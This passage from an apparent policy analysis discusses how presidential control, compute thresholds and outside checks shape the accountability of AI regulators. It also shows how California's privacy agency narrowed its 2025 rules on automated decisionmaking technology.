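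The Court upheld the firing in June 2026 by 6 votes to 3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an agency uses executive power when it makes and enforces binding rules, and that because this power belongs to the President, the President must be able to remove the people who exercise it. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies date from 1887. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator could not claim.

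The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote. If an AI commission had five members, at most three from one party, and needed four votes to move the threshold, the President's party could not move it alone. If the President fired the other two members, the remaining three could not move it either, which would prevent abuse but let the threshold go out of date.

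Justice Gorsuch added that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from an agency, since a President is unlikely to give it up. Congress could limit an AI regulator's scope much more easily in the original statute than in a later one.

### Favoring and punishing companies

Presidential control partly answers the complaint that unelected experts decide who is covered, since voters choose the President. But it also makes the threshold easier to use for or against a particular company. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and four developers' largest models took these amounts of compute.

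| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Covered at 10^26 | Covered at 8×10^25 | Covered at 3×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2×10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 9×10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| D | 6×10^25 | No | No | No |

A President who wanted to punish C could have the regulator lower the threshold to 8×10^25, and one who wanted to reward B could have it raised to 3×10^26. Neither rule would name a company. If the regulator could only raise the threshold, as under the FRONTIER Act, a President could not punish C this way but could still favor B.

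The political checks are weak here because they all depend on the President. The President could veto a disapproval resolution, the White House office that reviews rules works for the President, and *Slaughter* lets the President fire a commissioner who refuses to comply. An AI law needs some checks that do not depend on the White House.

### Checks from outside

A duty to give reasons is probably the most useful one, because a company can challenge the reasons in court. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights, and the Supreme Court rejected that reason as "contrived" based on the record. Such rulings are rare, since judges usually accept an agency's stated reason unless the evidence against it is strong. A statute could make favoritism easier to detect by requiring the regulator to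 explain what danger separates the models it covers from those it leaves out. In the example, it would have to explain why C's model was dangerous and D's was not.

It would help outsiders test that explanation if the regulator published how many companies each change added or released and what its tests found. But compute figures are often trade secrets, and with only four developers, even a count of companies could reveal one of those secrets. GAO could inspect the confidential figures for Congress, much as it reviewed the President's reasons for raising the supercomputer thresholds. GAO's routine reports on major rules would not be enough, because they cover only whether the agency followed the required procedures.

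An expert panel can put a technical objection on the record. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain any important departure from the advice of its outside science committee. But the EPA's head appoints the members, and administrations of both parties have dismissed the whole committee, one in 2021 and the other in 2025. Congress could give the members of an AI panel fixed, staggered terms and let bodies such as the National Academies choose some of them. An advisory panel does not use executive power, so *Slaughter* should be less of an obstacle.

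Inspectors general investigate misconduct within agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether a company had improperly influenced the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. An inspector general can obtain internal documents that a developer would struggle to get, but cannot reverse a rule. The position has also become less secure. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without the notice the law required, and a judge who found the firings unlawful did not reinstate them.

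### How California narrowed its rules on automated decisions

Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 and directed it to write rules on "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling". The law did not define that technology, so the agency had to decide how much AI to regulate. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each.

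The agency narrowed its definition with each main version. Syrenis, a privacy software company, reproduces the December 2023 draft, Reed and Favagehi give the text the agency formally proposed in November 2024, and Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the final version.

| Version | Software is covered if it uses personal information to |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Make or execute a decision, or facilitate a human one |
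| November 2024 | Execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it |
| Final, 2025 | Replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making |

The first draft would have covered a program that scores 500 job applicants for a recruiter, because the program helps the recruiter decide. The 2024 proposal would have covered it if the score was important enough to the decision. Under the final rules, the employer can avoid coverage if the recruiter understands the score, reviews it along with any other relevant information and has authority to decide differently. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the program has arguably rejected the other 480 without human involvement, so the rules may still apply.

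The California Privacy Protection Agency also shortened the list of activities that triggered duties. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency deleted its definition of artificial intelligence and the category of "extensive profiling", which had included profiling for behavioral advertising. The agency kept narrower requirements to assess the risks of some monitoring of workers, students and applicants.

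Business groups objected most forcefully. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce's comments, argued that the California Privacy Protection Agency had exceeded its authority and was encroaching on work that belonged to the legislature and governor. Another comment submitted to the agency argued that its power over automated decisions did not extend to human decisions made with a computer's help. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had sponsored the 2020 ballot measure, also thought the proposal went too far and voted against advancing it. Some legislators agreed, and Governor Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to warn about costs. Privacy and labor groups urged the board to keep the broader rules.

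IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports that the board revised the text in May and adopted it 5–0 in July. The state office that reviews regulations approved it in September. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

The agency estimated in May 2025 that the changes would reduce the first-year cost of the provisions on automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered by those provisions would no longer have to comply. The full package, which also requires cybersecurity audits, would have cost $3.5 billion in its first year as proposed in 2024. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates the cost of the final package at $4.8 billion over ten years.

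That statement is less helpful for judging whether the narrowing was wise. Its count of 52,326 affected businesses includes every business under the state's privacy law, even those that the new definition leaves out. The estimated $282 billion in benefits comes from reducing cybercrime, so it is almost no help in assessing the rules on automated decisions. The statement also puts the cost of the less strict alternative at $7.8 billion, which is more than the cost of the final rules and suggests that the agency did not calculate the two figures on the same basis. Lawmakers who want to use cost estimates as a check should require separate figures for each change of scope, including what people lose when a rule no longer protects them.

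The new definition looks more like a result of accountability than of regulatory capture. The objectors had a good legal argument, since "automated" most naturally describes decisions that a machine makes largely by itself. The agency held public hearings and published its changes, elected officials stated their objections openly, and board members appointed by four different authorities agreed on the result.

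Dropping advertising is harder to defend on those grounds, because the statute mentions profiling. The agency could reply that Californians already had a right to stop businesses from sharing their data for some targeted advertising. Still, the companies that gained from the change had lobbied for it, and the people who lost protection had much less money to lobby against it. That is consistent with industry influence, but it does not prove that the board put companies' interests ahead of its own judgment.

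The claim that the matter belonged to the legislature also looks weaker in hindsight. Legislators passed a bill in 2025 to regulate employers' use of automated decisions, but Newsom vetoed it in October, partly because he thought the state should first see how well the agency's new rules worked.
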